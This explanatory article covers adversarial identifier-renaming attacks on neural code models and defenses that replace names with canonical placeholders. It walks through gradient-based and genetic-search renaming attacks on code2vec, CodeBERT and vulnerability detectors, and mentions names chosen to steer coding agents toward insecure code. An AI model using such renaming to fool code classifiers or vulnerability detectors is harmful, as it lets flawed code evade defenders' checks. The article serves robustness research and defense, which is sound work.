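# Removing identifier names to make code models robust to renaming: methods, guarantees and the accuracy lost

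## What do names do in a program, and why do they make code models easy to fool?

Neural models of code take source code as input and predict something about it, such as a one-line summary, a fitting name for a function, or whether a line contains a bug. Researchers train them on large collections of programs written by people, and much of what the models can learn from those programs is in the names. Programmers choose names like `price` or `isEmpty` that usually describe the parts of a program well, but the computer doesn't use those descriptions when it runs the program. Anyone can therefore change the names without changing what the program does, and for many models a single change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. One defense is to remove the names before the code reaches the model, or to build the model so that names cannot affect its output. Renaming then can't fool the model,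 but the model also loses whatever it had learned from the names.

### Names, bindings and renaming

Here is a short function in Python:

```python
def total_price(prices, tax_rate):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return round(total * (1 + tax_rate), 2)
```

The programmer chose five names here: `total_price`, `prices`, `tax_rate`, `total` and `price`. These are identifiers, the names a programmer gives to variables, functions, parameters, fields and types. The word `round` is instead an external name, one declared outside this code (in this case by Python itself), and the function stops working if someone replaces it with an arbitrary word.

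Every identifier has a binding, the link between the place that declares the name and all the places that refer to it. The second line declares `total`, and the fourth and fifth lines refer back to it. A consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming, changes a declared name and all its references together:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        c = c + d
    return round(c * (1 + b), 2)
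```

As long as code that calls the function uses the new names, both versions return the same number for every input. Two programs that differ only in this way are alpha-equivalent. The new names must not collide with names already in use. Renaming `price` to `total`, for example, would make the loop overwrite the running sum, and the function would return twice the last price, plus tax.

The Python interpreter uses a name only to identify which uses belong together, so `c` works as well as `total`. A human reader can also learn the code's purpose from its names. In the first version, they make it immediately clear that the code computes a bill with tax. Someone reading the second can work out that it adds up a list and scales the sum, but nothing in the code shows that the numbers are amounts of money, and no analysis of the code could recover that with certainty.

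### How names reach the model

A network computes with numbers, so it must first turn each name into a list of numbers. Much of the early evidence concerns code2vec, a model that predicts the name of a Java method (a function belonging to a class) from its body. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*. The model breaks the method's syntax tree into paths between leaves, which include the variable names. It looks up a learned vector for each path and for the leaf at either end, combines these in a weighted sum to get one vector for the whole method, and compares that vector with one for every method name it knows. Other models read a name character by character, or split it into the word fragments that language models use.

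All these designs encode `total` and `c` as different numbers, so two alpha-equivalent programs can be different inputs, and nothing in the architecture forces the outputs to agree. Training on ordinary code does little to encourage matching outputs either, because the names there are so informative.

A simple count gives an idea of how well variable names predict a method's name. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) calculated what fraction of each variable name's appearances in the training data fell in methods with a given name. They then took methods that code2vec had named correctly and renamed one variable in each, using the variable names that scored highest for the method name `mergeFrom`. The prediction switched to `mergeFrom` about 91% of the time, even though the technique uses no knowledge of the network's internals. The link between variable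 names and method names is weaker for some methods. With `isEmpty` as the target, the same technique worked in fewer than 2% of cases.

### The attack on code2vec

A renaming attack is a search for a consistent renaming that makes a model's output wrong. Yefet and colleagues' main contribution was a way to run that search using the model's gradients.

Training a network adjusts its weights θ to lower a loss J, which is large when the output is far from the correct label. The gradient of J gives the direction of the adjustment. The attack instead holds θ fixed and takes the gradient of J with respect to the input, here the name of one variable. A name normally enters the network as a row number in a table of vectors, and the derivative with respect to a row number is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore writes the name as a one-hot vector v, which has one position for every name in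 the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying v by the table selects the same row, and the multiplication has a useful derivative.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to give method c a particular wrong label, y_bad. One step of size η is

v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad)

which lowers the loss for the wrong label. If any wrong label will do, the attacker starts from the correct label y and climbs instead:

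v′ = v + η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y)

Each entry of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding name had slightly more weight. The result v′ is a blend of many names, which no program can contain, so the attack picks the name with the largest entry in v′. It checks that no other variable already has that name, renames the variable everywhere it occurs, and runs the model to see whether the label has changed.

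The gradient is only a local estimate, so the most promising name may fail. In that case the attack takes another step from the new name. It can also test the top few names at each step. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues allowed two candidates per step and two steps, a search that takes a few seconds at most. The attack changes only one variable in the method, but it requires access to the gradients of the target model or of a model the attacker has trained to imitate it.

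Yefet and colleagues use the running example of a Java method that sorts an array of integers by repeatedly swapping neighbors. Given the body, code2vec predicts the name `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the parameter `array` to `mstyleids` changes the prediction to `get`, with an even higher probability of 99.99%. Renaming it to `possiblematches` produces `indexOf`, and `ttypes` produces `contains`. Yefet and colleagues chose these wrong predictions arbitrarily, then searched for parameter names that would produce them. The rest of the code stays the same, including the loops, the comparison, the swap and a variable called `swapped`.

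Over the whole test, code2vec kept its correct prediction in 6.00% of cases when a gradient attack renamed variables to cause any wrong answer. It kept 34.10% when the names were drawn at random from the training vocabulary, with the same number of tries. The random result is in a way more worrying, because about two thirds of the correct predictions changed without the attacker needing a method for choosing names. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder, with between 10% and 83% of predictions withstanding the gradient attack, depending on the answer wanted.

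Yefet and colleagues attacked only methods that code2vec had first named correctly and that had a variable to rename, so these percentages are not shares of all methods. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it answers correctly under every change the attacker may make. The 6% is closer to the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy. If a model had a clean accuracy of 60% and 6% of its correct answers survived, its robust accuracy would be 3.6%. That figure would be an upper limit, because a search that stops after two steps can miss a harmful name.

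The same attack did less damage to two graph neural networks, which represent a program as a graph with links between related parts. The networks had to choose the right variable for a blank in C# code, and the attacker could rename only a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong one. In one case, renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method led the network to fill the blank with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`, a bug that still compiles. The two networks kept 57.99% and 83.55% of their correct choices. The task may explain part of the difference from code2vec, because these networks choose among at most a handful of variables, while code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names.

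### Renaming without an attacker

This weakness matters even without an attacker, because programmers rename variables all the time. Rabin and colleagues tested the effect of giving one variable a neutral name of the form `var0`. In their example, code2vec correctly predicts the name `compareTo` for a short comparison method, but predicts `getCount` after the variable `other` is renamed to `var0`. More than 75,000 Java classes on GitHub contained `var0` at the time, so the new name is not unusual.

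Rabin and colleagues found that renaming one variable changed 44.85% of the predictions of code2vec, 48.46% of those of its successor code2seq, and 33.39% of those of GGNN, a graph network. They call the property these models lack "generalizability" and reserve "robustness" for inputs that an adversary has crafted. Unlike the attack results above, these figures include changes from one wrong name to another, and the test data held almost three times as many wrongly predicted methods as correctly predicted ones. Correct predictions changed less often. Across the study's six kinds of harmless edit, including renaming, between 10% and 43% of code2vec's correct predictions changed, compared with 38% to 76% of its wrong ones. For GGNN, the share of correct predictions that changed never exceeded 9%.

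More training data made code2vec somewhat more robust, reducing the share of predictions that changed under renaming from 54.92% with the smallest training set to 42.06% with the largest. GGNN's graph includes explicit links for part of the data flow between variables, which may be why the model depends less on names to connect one use of a variable with another.

### Later models

The field has since moved on to models that are pre-trained on large bodies of code and then fine-tuned for a task. These models read names as fragments in a long sequence of text. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, March 2025) presents a benchmark of renaming attacks on three such models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5). The attacker sees only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. A language model proposes replacement names, the attack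 keeps those most similar to the original, and a search algorithm selects which variables to rename and what to call them.

The table gives results for one of the strongest searches, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the renamings that have come closest to fooling the model. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then the share of correct predictions that the attack overturned, both in percent.

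| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the author of a program | 82.58 / 38.53 | 75.00 / 65.66 | 78.03 / 74.76 |
| Decide whether two programs do the same thing | 93.68 / 25.43 | 96.28 / 21.24 | 95.55 / 3.79 |
| Identify the problem a program solves | 95.25 / 56.27 | 97.07 / 48.72 | 92.07 / 62.97 |
| Detect a vulnerable function | 63.98 / 41.08 | 62.45 / 75.90 | 62.74 / 77.01 |

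On the third task, CodeBERT's accuracy would drop from 95% to roughly 42% under attack. In one example, changing `count` to `nil` in a 20-line program made the model assign it to a different programming-contest problem. The attack's effect varies a great deal by task and was smallest when models compared two programs. On average, the attack overturned more of GraphCodeBERT's predictions than of CodeBERT's, even though GraphCodeBERT's pre-training includes data flow, which seemed to help GGNN.

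Replacement names can fool a model without looking strange to developers. Three developers who rated a small sample flagged nearly all the random character strings as unnatural, but fewer than 10% of the names chosen for similarity to the original. Averaged over models and tasks, attacks using the similar names succeeded 49% of the time, almost as often as attacks using random strings, which succeeded 53% of the time.

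Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer test on models of the same generation. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, they ran ALERT, an existing attack that only renames identifiers, on vulnerability detectors. It overturned 50% of CodeBERT's correct predictions, 62% of CodeGPT's and 76% of CodeT5's. The detectors were only about 64% accurate before the attack, so even their correct predictions were not very reliable.

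There is less evidence for large language models, and most of it comes from random renaming rather than a search for harmful names. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions before and after replacing the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy went from 99.24% to 98.37%, GPT-5 Nano's from 97.20% to 93.88%, and GPT-5.2's from 99.24% to 75.75%. But GPT-5.2 also fell to about 80% when only the inputs to the functions changed, and to 76% on the original functions and inputs when the researchers reworded the prompt, so its drop should not be attributed to names. Familiarity with the published benchmark would explain the pattern at least as well. In tests on six coding agents, *NameTrap* (2026) found that deliberately chosen names steered the agents toward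 insecure code more often than random or neutral names did.

The developer of a code model can respond in three ways: train it on code with altered names so that it relies on them less; screen the input for names that fit badly with the surrounding code and mask them; or remove the influence of names entirely, with placeholders or through the design of the network. Yefet and colleagues tried versions of all three on code2vec. Training on altered names and screening both leave names in use, so the protection depends on which names the attacker finds. In the benchmark of Wen and colleagues, attacks still succeeded 37% of the time on average after training on altered names. Removing the influence of names gives all alpha-equivalent programs the same output, so robust accuracy against consistent renaming equals whatever clean accuracy the model keeps without the names.

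## How are names replaced by canonical placeholders?

The simplest way to hide names from a model is to rewrite the code before it reaches the model. A preprocessing tool replaces each variable name with a placeholder such as `VAR1`, without changing the network. If the tool turns all alpha-equivalent programs into the same text, that text is their canonical form. Replacing the names is easier than working out which uses belong to which variable and which names the tool can change without breaking the program.

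### From source code to placeholders

A typical tool works in six steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, in which every name is a separate leaf.
2. Resolve the scopes, linking each use of a name to the declaration it refers to under the rules of the language.
3. Decide which declarations may change.
4. Walk through the tree in a fixed order and give each of those declarations the next free placeholder.
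5. Rewrite every declaration and all its references in a single pass.
6. Check that no placeholder collides with a name that stayed, and that the new tree differs from the old one only in its names.

The tax function `total_price` contains twelve names, counting repeats. Eleven of them refer to five declarations inside the function (in Python, the first assignment to a variable serves as its declaration). The twelfth is `round`, which has no declaration there and therefore stays. Numbering the five declarations in order of appearance gives this output, with comments added to show the old names:

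```python
def VAR1(VAR2, VAR3):        # total_price, prices, tax_rate
    VAR4 = 0                 # total
    for VAR5 in VAR2:        # price
        VAR4 = VAR4 + VAR5
    return round(VAR4 * (1 + VAR3), 2)
```

The alpha-equivalent version with the names `f`, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` produces exactly the same text.

The tax function would come out the same under a plain search-and-replace, because each of its names has only one meaning. That isn't always so:

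```python
def scale(x, items):
    return x * sum(map(lambda x: x + 1, items))
```

The `x` inside the `lambda` (a small unnamed function) is a different variable from the parameter `x`, but a tool that matches names by spelling would call both of them `VAR2`. The result would still run correctly. If the programmer had written `lambda y: y + 1` instead, however, the tool would give `y` its own placeholder, so two alpha-equivalent programs would produce different texts. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by first giving every declaration a distinct name, which takes on the order of n log n steps for an expression of size n.

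Collisions are a practical concern because programmers also use names that look like placeholders, such as `var0`, which Rabin and colleagues often found in Java code. Suppose a program has a variable `VAR2` that should become `VAR1`, and a variable `VAR1` that should become `VAR2`. Replacing one after the other would merge the two variables, so step 5 replaces all the names at once. If an external name is `VAR1`, the tool can skip that number. All alpha-equivalent versions of the program contain the same external names, so the tool skips the same number in each.

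Such tools are easy to get wrong. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can identify which model wrote a piece of code, used one on 3,084 solutions to short Python exercises. The tool renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to `v_0`, `v_1` and so on, then regenerates the code from the syntax tree, which also removes layout differences. The first version missed the parameters of `lambda` functions and the names of nested functions. The second version broke imports inside function bodies. After each fix, the researchers had to rerun the model judgments whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second.

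### The test for exact invariance

Write C for the rewriting step and P and Q for two programs. C is exactly invariant if

C(P) = C(Q) whenever P and Q are alpha-equivalent,

where the equals sign means the same text, character for character. One differing placeholder is enough to fail.

*Names Don't Matter* (2026), which concerns networks for formal reasoning, defines which renamings are permitted. It divides the vocabulary V into interchangeable tokens Vᵢ, such as the names of bound variables, and tokens Vₙ with a fixed identity. An alpha-renaming is any bijection f: V → V that permutes Vᵢ and leaves Vₙ unchanged. Because f is one-to-one, it never gives two variables the same name. The test is then whether C(f(P)) = C(P) for every such f.

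This definition is slightly too narrow for real code. The mapping f changes every occurrence of a token in the same way, so it can't rename the `x` of the `lambda` in `scale` without also renaming the parameter `x`, even though renaming only the `lambda`'s `x` would be consistent. Giving every declaration a distinct name first solves this problem.

Passing the test is not enough, because a tool that turned every program into an empty file would pass. The placeholders must also preserve the information the model needs, and the common schemes differ a good deal in how well they do this.

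### Placeholder schemes compared

The table shows two lines of the tax function under six schemes. In the last two rows, numbers marked with `%` or `@` replace names.

| Scheme | Inside the loop | Last line |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | `total = total + price` | `return round(total * (1 + tax_rate), 2)` |
| One symbol for all | `UNK = UNK + UNK` | `return round(UNK * (1 + UNK), 2)` |
| Order of appearance | `VAR4 = VAR4 + VAR5` | `return round(VAR4 * (1 + VAR3), 2)` |
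| Role and number | `var0 = var0 + var1` | `return round(var0 * (1 + para1), 2)` |
| Random names | `KQZT = KQZT + WMBA` | `return round(KQZT * (1 + PLRX), 2)` |
| De Bruijn indices | `%1 = %1 + %0` | `return round(%0 * (1 + %1), 2)` |
| Distance to previous use | `@3 = @1 + @4` | `return round(@2 * (1 + @8), 2)` |

The symbol `UNK`, for "unknown", comes from a common way of limiting a model's vocabulary, which keeps the most frequent names and replaces all the others with one token. Replacing every variable with `UNK` passes the invariance test, but it also removes the information about which occurrences refer to the same variable, so `UNK = UNK + UNK` doesn't show that the loop adds to a running sum.

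*A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2021) gives an example of a bug that is hidden when variable names are replaced with `UNK`. The code opens a file with `open(myfnm) as myfp` and then calls `myfnm.read()`, although it should call `myfp.read()`. With `UNK` in place of both names, the faulty and corrected code are identical, so no model could tell them apart. With numbered placeholders, the variable after `as` and the one before `.read()` have different placeholders, so a model can distinguish them.

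Numbering variables by first appearance removes only the words in their names and preserves every binding. The numbers still record the order in which variables appear, so inserting a new declaration shifts all the later ones. This order can also reveal the answer during training. Chirkova and Troshin created training examples by putting the wrong variable into working functions, and they inserted the bug before numbering the variables. Otherwise, a misplaced `VAR5` could have appeared before `VAR4` and revealed the bug's position. They also tried numbering the rare names in each snippet by frequency, with `VAR1` as the most frequent, and found no difference in quality. That variant is also exactly invariant to renaming, as long as the tool breaks ties by position and not by spelling.

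A placeholder can also keep some facts about the variable that don't depend on its name. The role-based names in the table distinguish parameters from local variables. *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (Compton, Frank and colleagues, 2020) also includes the type. In its example, `return input + Integer.toString(count);` becomes `return param_string_1 + Integer.toString(local_int_1);`, and the field `objCount` becomes `field_int_1`. The renamed line still shows that the method joins a string to a number. Java declares its types, so the tool can usually find them, and it writes `unk` for the type when it can't. Python code often doesn't declare types. The tax function, for example, doesn't state that `prices` is a list.

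If a type label is copied from a class that the programmer wrote, such as `Invoice`, renaming the class changes the placeholder. Type labels also need numbers to distinguish variables of the same type. Chirkova and Troshin mention an earlier system for repairing students' programs that replaced variables with their types alone, which loses track of repeated uses in much the same way as `UNK`.

Replacing names with random ones doesn't guarantee invariance to renaming. Compton and colleagues trained a version of code2vec on Java in which each variable had a random string such as `FDGHSXJF`, to stop the model from learning anything from the names. Chirkova and Troshin tried a milder form, which draws numbered placeholders at random from a large pool and might turn a line into `VAR38 = np.sin(VAR801) + VAR801`. The pool has to be at least as large as the longest snippet, or two variables might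 have to share a placeholder. With both methods, processing the same program twice gives two different texts, and the model may answer differently each time. An attacker could therefore look for a wrong answer by resubmitting the same code, without renaming anything. Averaging the model's output over all possible draws would remove the dependence on names, but a single prediction uses only one draw.

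Code2vec happens to avoid this problem. It looks up whole names in a fixed vocabulary and, as Compton and colleagues point out, replaces the random strings with `UNK` because they aren't in that vocabulary. The network therefore gets the same input every time but loses the bindings, as with any use of `UNK`.

A random name also has to stay the same throughout the program. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares two ways of replacing the artificial names that Ghidra, which turns machine code back into readable source, gives to variables and functions. The first draws one permutation of the names and applies it everywhere, which preserves every link between the place that sets a value and the places that use it. The second breaks those links by drawing a new name at each occurrence, so the result is no longer a renaming of the same program.

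Chirkova and Troshin mainly proposed replacing only rare names with numbered placeholders and keeping frequent names, because those help the model. This worked better than `UNK` for code completion and bug fixing, but it isn't invariant to renaming. For example, if the vocabulary contains `total` and `count` but not `acc_sum`, the tool's output for the tax function depends on which of the three the programmer uses for the running sum. It keeps `total` or `count` but replaces `acc_sum` with a placeholder. An attacker can therefore still change the model's input by choosing names from the vocabulary, as Yefet and colleagues' attack on code2vec already did.

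### Numbers in place of names

The lambda calculus, a minimal formal language, has the same renaming problem, since λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 are both the function that adds one to its input. *Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies* (de Bruijn, 1972) removes the names altogether and replaces each use of a variable with a number that gives the distance to the λ that declares it. De Bruijn counted from one, but Maziarz and colleagues count from zero, so in their notation λx.λy.x+y*7 becomes λ.λ.%1+%0*7. The `y` becomes %0 because it belongs to the nearest λ, and the `x` becomes %1 because it belongs to the next one out.

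Applying this to the tax function means treating each declaration as a λ and the loop variable as local to the loop. (Python keeps `price` alive after the loop, but nothing uses it there.) Within the loop, `price` is the most recent declaration and becomes `%0`, while `total` becomes `%1`. After the loop, `price` is treated as out of scope, so `total` becomes `%0` and `tax_rate` becomes `%1`. The number for `total` therefore changes, and `%0` and `%1` each stand for different variables on neighboring lines. The encoding keeps every binding and passes the invariance test, but readers have to count declarations at every use.

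De Bruijn claimed that his notation was good for computers and for proofs about formulas, but not that people would find it easy to read, and he expected programs to translate into it and back. A model trained on ordinary source code may well be in a similar position to the human reader. Names without a declaration in the formula also become numbers, which refer to a separate ordered list. In his example, the list is z, v, w, y. A 7 beneath three λs refers to z, because the first three counts pass the λs and the other four move along the list from the right.

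Baker (1995), in *On Finding Duplication and Near-Duplication in Large Software Systems*, instead replaced each name with the distance to its previous use. Her program, dup, looks for passages that a programmer has copied and then edited by renaming variables, which an ordinary text comparison misses. The first occurrence of each name becomes 0, and every later one becomes the number of positions since the last. If `a` and `b` are fixed symbols and the other letters are names, then `axybxay` and `auvbuav` both become `a00b3a4`. Two strings have the same encoding if and only if a one-to-one replacement of names turns one into the other, so the encoding passes the invariance test.

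The distances in the table count only the names that may change. The four occurrences of `total` in the function become `@0`, `@3`, `@1` and `@2`, so the variable has no fixed label, and a model would have to follow a chain of pointers to connect its uses. However, the encoding makes fragments easy to compare. When dup considers a passage on its own, it sets any distance that reaches back beyond the start of the passage to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. With numbering by first appearance, cutting off the start of a program can change every number that follows.

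In one production file of 2,846 lines, Baker found that exact matches of at least 15 lines covered 24% of the code, while matches that allowed renaming covered 85%. Baker's tool, Dup, is looser than alpha-equivalence because it also lets constants, structure fields and the names of called functions vary, so two matching passages may do different things. In the X Window System, a large graphics program, one passage uses the fields `lbearing` and `rbearing` where its match uses `left` and `right`. This looseness helps to find copied code, but a tool that prepares code for a model would lose information the program depends on if it replaced all of these constants and names.

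De Bruijn indices are less suitable for comparing parts of a program, as Maziarz and colleagues show. In `λt.foo (λx.x+t) (λy.λx.x+t)`, the function `λx.x+t` occurs twice, but the first copy becomes `λ.%0+%1` and the second becomes `λ.%0+%2`, because an extra λ separates the second from the declaration of `t`. Different functions can also become identical. In `λt.foo (λx.t*(x+1)) (λy.λx.y*(x+1))`, the two inner functions multiply by different variables, but both become `λ.%1*(%0+1)`.

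One remedy, the locally nameless representation, encodes each part as if it stood alone, with numbers for variables declared inside it and original names for the rest. The theorem prover Lean uses this method, which requires going through the whole body again at every λ and is therefore slow for deeply nested code. Maziarz and colleagues found a faster way to compute a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of each part. For each part, their algorithm records its shape, with holes for outside variables, and keeps a map from each outside variable to the positions of its holes. When it reaches λx, it moves the positions of `x` from the map into the shape and discards the name. It combines the map's entries with exclusive-or, an operation whose result doesn't depend on their order, so it can update one entry without recomputing the others. The total time grows as n(log n)², and alpha-equivalent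 parts always get the same hash. Different parts can also share a hash by chance, but the probability falls exponentially with the number of bits in the hash.

Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers (2024), in *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence*, reduced the time to n log n and changed what counts as equal. Before comparing two parts of a program, their method looks up variables defined outside those parts in the surrounding program, whereas ordinary alpha-equivalence compares only the names of these variables. Maziarz and colleagues mention preparing code for machine learning as one use of such hashes, such as adding links between equal parts of a program graph.

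### Names that have to stay

Step 3 of the algorithm, deciding what may change, depends on the language and on how much of the program the tool can see. The following are difficult or impossible to rename:

- External names, such as `round`. The same goes for methods that a library calls by a fixed name, like `toString` in Java, even when the programmer has written the method.
- Fields and public interfaces. The class that declares `price` in `order.price` may be in another file, and a Python snippet need not reveal which class it is. Other programs may also rely on the name of a field or function.
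- Keyword arguments. Python allows the call `total_price(prices=cart, tax_rate=0.2)`, which fails after a change to the parameter names unless the tool finds and rewrites the call as well.
- Names used through reflection, where a running program looks up its own parts by name. `getattr(order, "price")` fetches a field using a string, and a program can build that string from a user's input, so a tool can't find every case in advance.
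- Words in strings. Altering an error message changes what the program prints. A message like `"tax rate must be positive"` therefore stays, and describes the parameter about as well as its name did. Comments contain similar hints, but the tool can delete them because they don't affect how the program runs.
- Names in code that does not parse, such as a function someone is still typing. Without a tree the tool can't resolve the scopes. Even a fragment that parses can mislead it, because in Python an assignment near the end of a function determines whether a name is local at the beginning.

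The tools differ in which names they replace. Compton and colleagues renamed fields, while *Style, Not Self* leaves all attributes, imported names and strings unchanged. It also keeps the names of top-level functions and classes because the tests call them. Only four of its 3,084 solutions failed to parse, and for these the tool only removed the comments and docstrings (descriptions written as strings). Losses can be larger on files from real projects. Compton and colleagues' tool could not process some Java files, which reduced the training data from about 15.3 million examples to 13.7 million.

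Keeping a true external name doesn't weaken the invariance, because every alpha-equivalent version of the code contains that name. A field, however, can be renamed consistently if its class and all its uses are in the code. If a tool conservatively keeps such a field's name, an attacker can still rename the field and change the model's input.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) set out explicit rules for this decision in Face/Off, a framework for testing how language models respond to renamed code. A name is eligible only if the snippet contains its binding, so functions, attributes and variables from outside keep their names. The rules also exclude names that can affect how the running program looks something up or interacts with its surroundings. The eligible names become `func0`, `para0`, `var0` and so on. A check then confirms that the syntax tree is identical apart from the renamed tokens.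 Where the transformation failed, the researchers completed it by hand so that every naming condition had the same 600 samples. Such manual work would hardly be possible for a tool that prepares millions of files.

Face/Off also replaces the function's name in a description if the exact name appears there, which happened in only 2 of the 600 descriptions. It leaves parameter names and other words in the description unchanged, because they may be part of what the task asks about. Tests that run the function call it by its new name.

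For external names, Shen and colleagues tried a workaround in a separate experiment. They added a line that gives the external object a local name, and used that name from then on. In the tax function, it could look like this:

```python
ext0 = round

def func0(para0, para1):
    var0 = 0
    for var1 in para0:
        var0 = var0 + var1
    return ext0(var0 * (1 + para1), 2)
```

The function behaves as before, because `ext0` refers to the same object as `round`. But the program now has an extra statement, so it is no longer alpha-equivalent to the original. Shen and colleagues therefore compared it with versions that had a similar added block of code that does nothing. The word `round` also remains in the first line, where a model can still read it.

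## What does canonicalization guarantee, and what must it give up?

If a tool converts all alpha-equivalent programs to the same text, renaming can't change the answer of a model that reads only that text. This guarantee is easy to prove and holds for any kind of model. But it also limits accuracy in a way that more training can't fix, because programs that differ only in their names sometimes need different answers. In *Robustness Against Relational Adversary*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) work out both the guarantee and the limit for a framework called normalize-and-predict, which converts every program to a canonical form, then trains and runs the model only on canonical forms.

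### The attacker as a graph

The framework describes an attacker by a relation R, the set of pairs (P, Q) where the attacker may turn program P into program Q in one step. The attacker may take any number of steps and has full access to the model and its defense. For renaming, one step consistently renames a single declared name. Some changes need several steps. For example, to swap the names `a` and `b`, the attacker renames `a` to a spare name, then `b` to `a`, then the spare name to `b`.

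This relation forms a graph with a point for every program and an arrow from P to Q for every permitted step. Two programs are in the same component of the graph if a chain of arrows connects them, regardless of the arrows' directions. With renaming, each component contains one program under every possible choice of names. The tax function `total_price` is in the same component as its version with the names `f`, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. A function that multiplies the prices instead of adding them is in a different component.

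A normalizer C maps every program in a component to the same member of that component. Numbering the names by first appearance does exactly this, since the version with `VAR1` to `VAR5` is itself a consistent renaming of the tax function. De Bruijn indices don't produce a valid Python program, but they work equally well here, because the guarantee only needs one fixed output per component. The developer trains a classifier f on the outputs of C, and the system answers f(C(P)) for a new program P. The proof that it is robust takes two lines:

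1. If the attacker can turn P into Q, a path of arrows connects them, so they are in the same component and C(P) = C(Q).
2. Therefore f(C(P)) = f(C(Q)), whatever f is.

The proof holds for any model f, however it was trained. A model trained only on ordinary code would be just as robust behind the normalizer, though probably less accurate, because code full of placeholders would be unfamiliar to it. If a model draws its answers at random, as language models often do, the guarantee covers the probabilities of the answers, not each draw. The proof also assumes that the tool computes C correctly. A tool that overlooks the parameters of `lambda` functions, as the first version in *Style, Not Self* did, can give different outputs for two programs in the same component. The guarantee covers only the steps in R. Inserting an unused variable isn't a renaming, so it moves the program to another component,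 where the model may answer differently.

The converse also holds. If a classifier gives two programs in the same component different labels, the label must change at a single step somewhere on the path between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that a classifier is robust throughout a component only if it gives every program there the same label. Any complete defense against renaming therefore has to treat alpha-equivalent programs alike, whether or not it uses placeholders.

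### The best accuracy without names

A classifier that sees only canonical forms gives one label to a whole component. It is right about the programs that have this label and wrong about the others. Let μ(P) be the probability that program P comes up, and η(P, l) the probability that its correct label is l. If the classifier answers l for component K, that component contributes the sum of μ(P) η(P, l) over its programs to the accuracy. The best answer is the label with the largest sum, and adding up the components gives the highest accuracy that any such classifier can reach:

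Acc* = Σ_K max_l Σ_{P ∈ K} μ(P) η(P, l)

This number is the best clean accuracy and also the best robust accuracy, since no renaming changes any of the answers.

Getters, short methods that return the value of a field, make a simple example. Suppose that a model has to predict a method's name from the rest of the code, as code2vec does, and that the data contains these two methods:

```java
int getWidth()  { return this.width; }
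int getHeight() { return this.height; }
```

With the method's own name hidden and the field renamed, both become

```java
int FUNC1() { return this.FIELD1; }
```

If 60% of the methods with this form are `getWidth` and 40% are `getHeight`, the best strategy is to always answer `getWidth`, which is right 60% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the two names would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A larger network or more training data can't get past 60%, because the two inputs are the same text. A model that reads the field name can have a clean accuracy of 100% on these methods. But if it relies on that name, an attacker can swap `width` and `height`, which makes every answer wrong and reduces robust accuracy to zero.

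The accuracy lost over a whole test depends on how common such methods are. If the getters made up a tenth of all methods and the model predicted every other name perfectly, its accuracy could be at most 96%.

Putting more programs into the same component can lower the best possible accuracy but never raise it. Wang and colleagues prove that when one extra permitted change joins two components, this accuracy falls unless both have the same most likely label. For instance, a tool that also erased declared types would merge the `int` getters with the `String` getters. If `getName` was the most common label for the `String` getters, the model could no longer predict both `getName` and `getWidth` correctly. This is a reason to keep every fact about a variable that the attacker can't change, such as a declared library type.

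The formula gives only a ceiling on accuracy. Short getters occur in thousands of projects, but a thirty-line method may well have a canonical form that nothing else in the dataset shares. Counting labels would then put that method's ceiling at 100%, but only because no identical form with another label has turned up. The model still has to infer the label from the code's structure, and its accuracy may be far below the ceiling. Measured losses on real tasks therefore include both the ambiguity that the formula captures and the difficulty of learning without names.

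In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, a separate group (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proved the same limit for networks that are invariant by construction, meaning that their design forces equivalent inputs to get the same output. Their first example is a network whose output stays the same when a handwritten digit is rotated by 180 degrees. This doesn't reduce accuracy on a 0 or an 8, but the network can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. In a small worked case, two equivalent inputs have different labels and occur with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, while all other equivalent inputs share a label. The network must get one of the two wrong, so its error is at least 0.3. A network that can represent any invariant function can achieve exactly this minimum.

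*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives an earlier form of the bound, which weights all equivalent inputs equally. With equal weights, the ceiling for the two getters would be 50% instead of 60%. The 2023 theorem drops this assumption, so it fits code better, because programmers write `width` far more often than `mstyleids`.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

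In the getter example, the best name-free model predicts `getWidth` for every `getHeight` method, however the identifiers are renamed. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness from robust accuracy. Robustness is the share of inputs for which no permitted change alters the prediction, right or wrong, while robust accuracy also requires the prediction to be right. The name-free model has a robustness of 100% and a robust accuracy of 60%.

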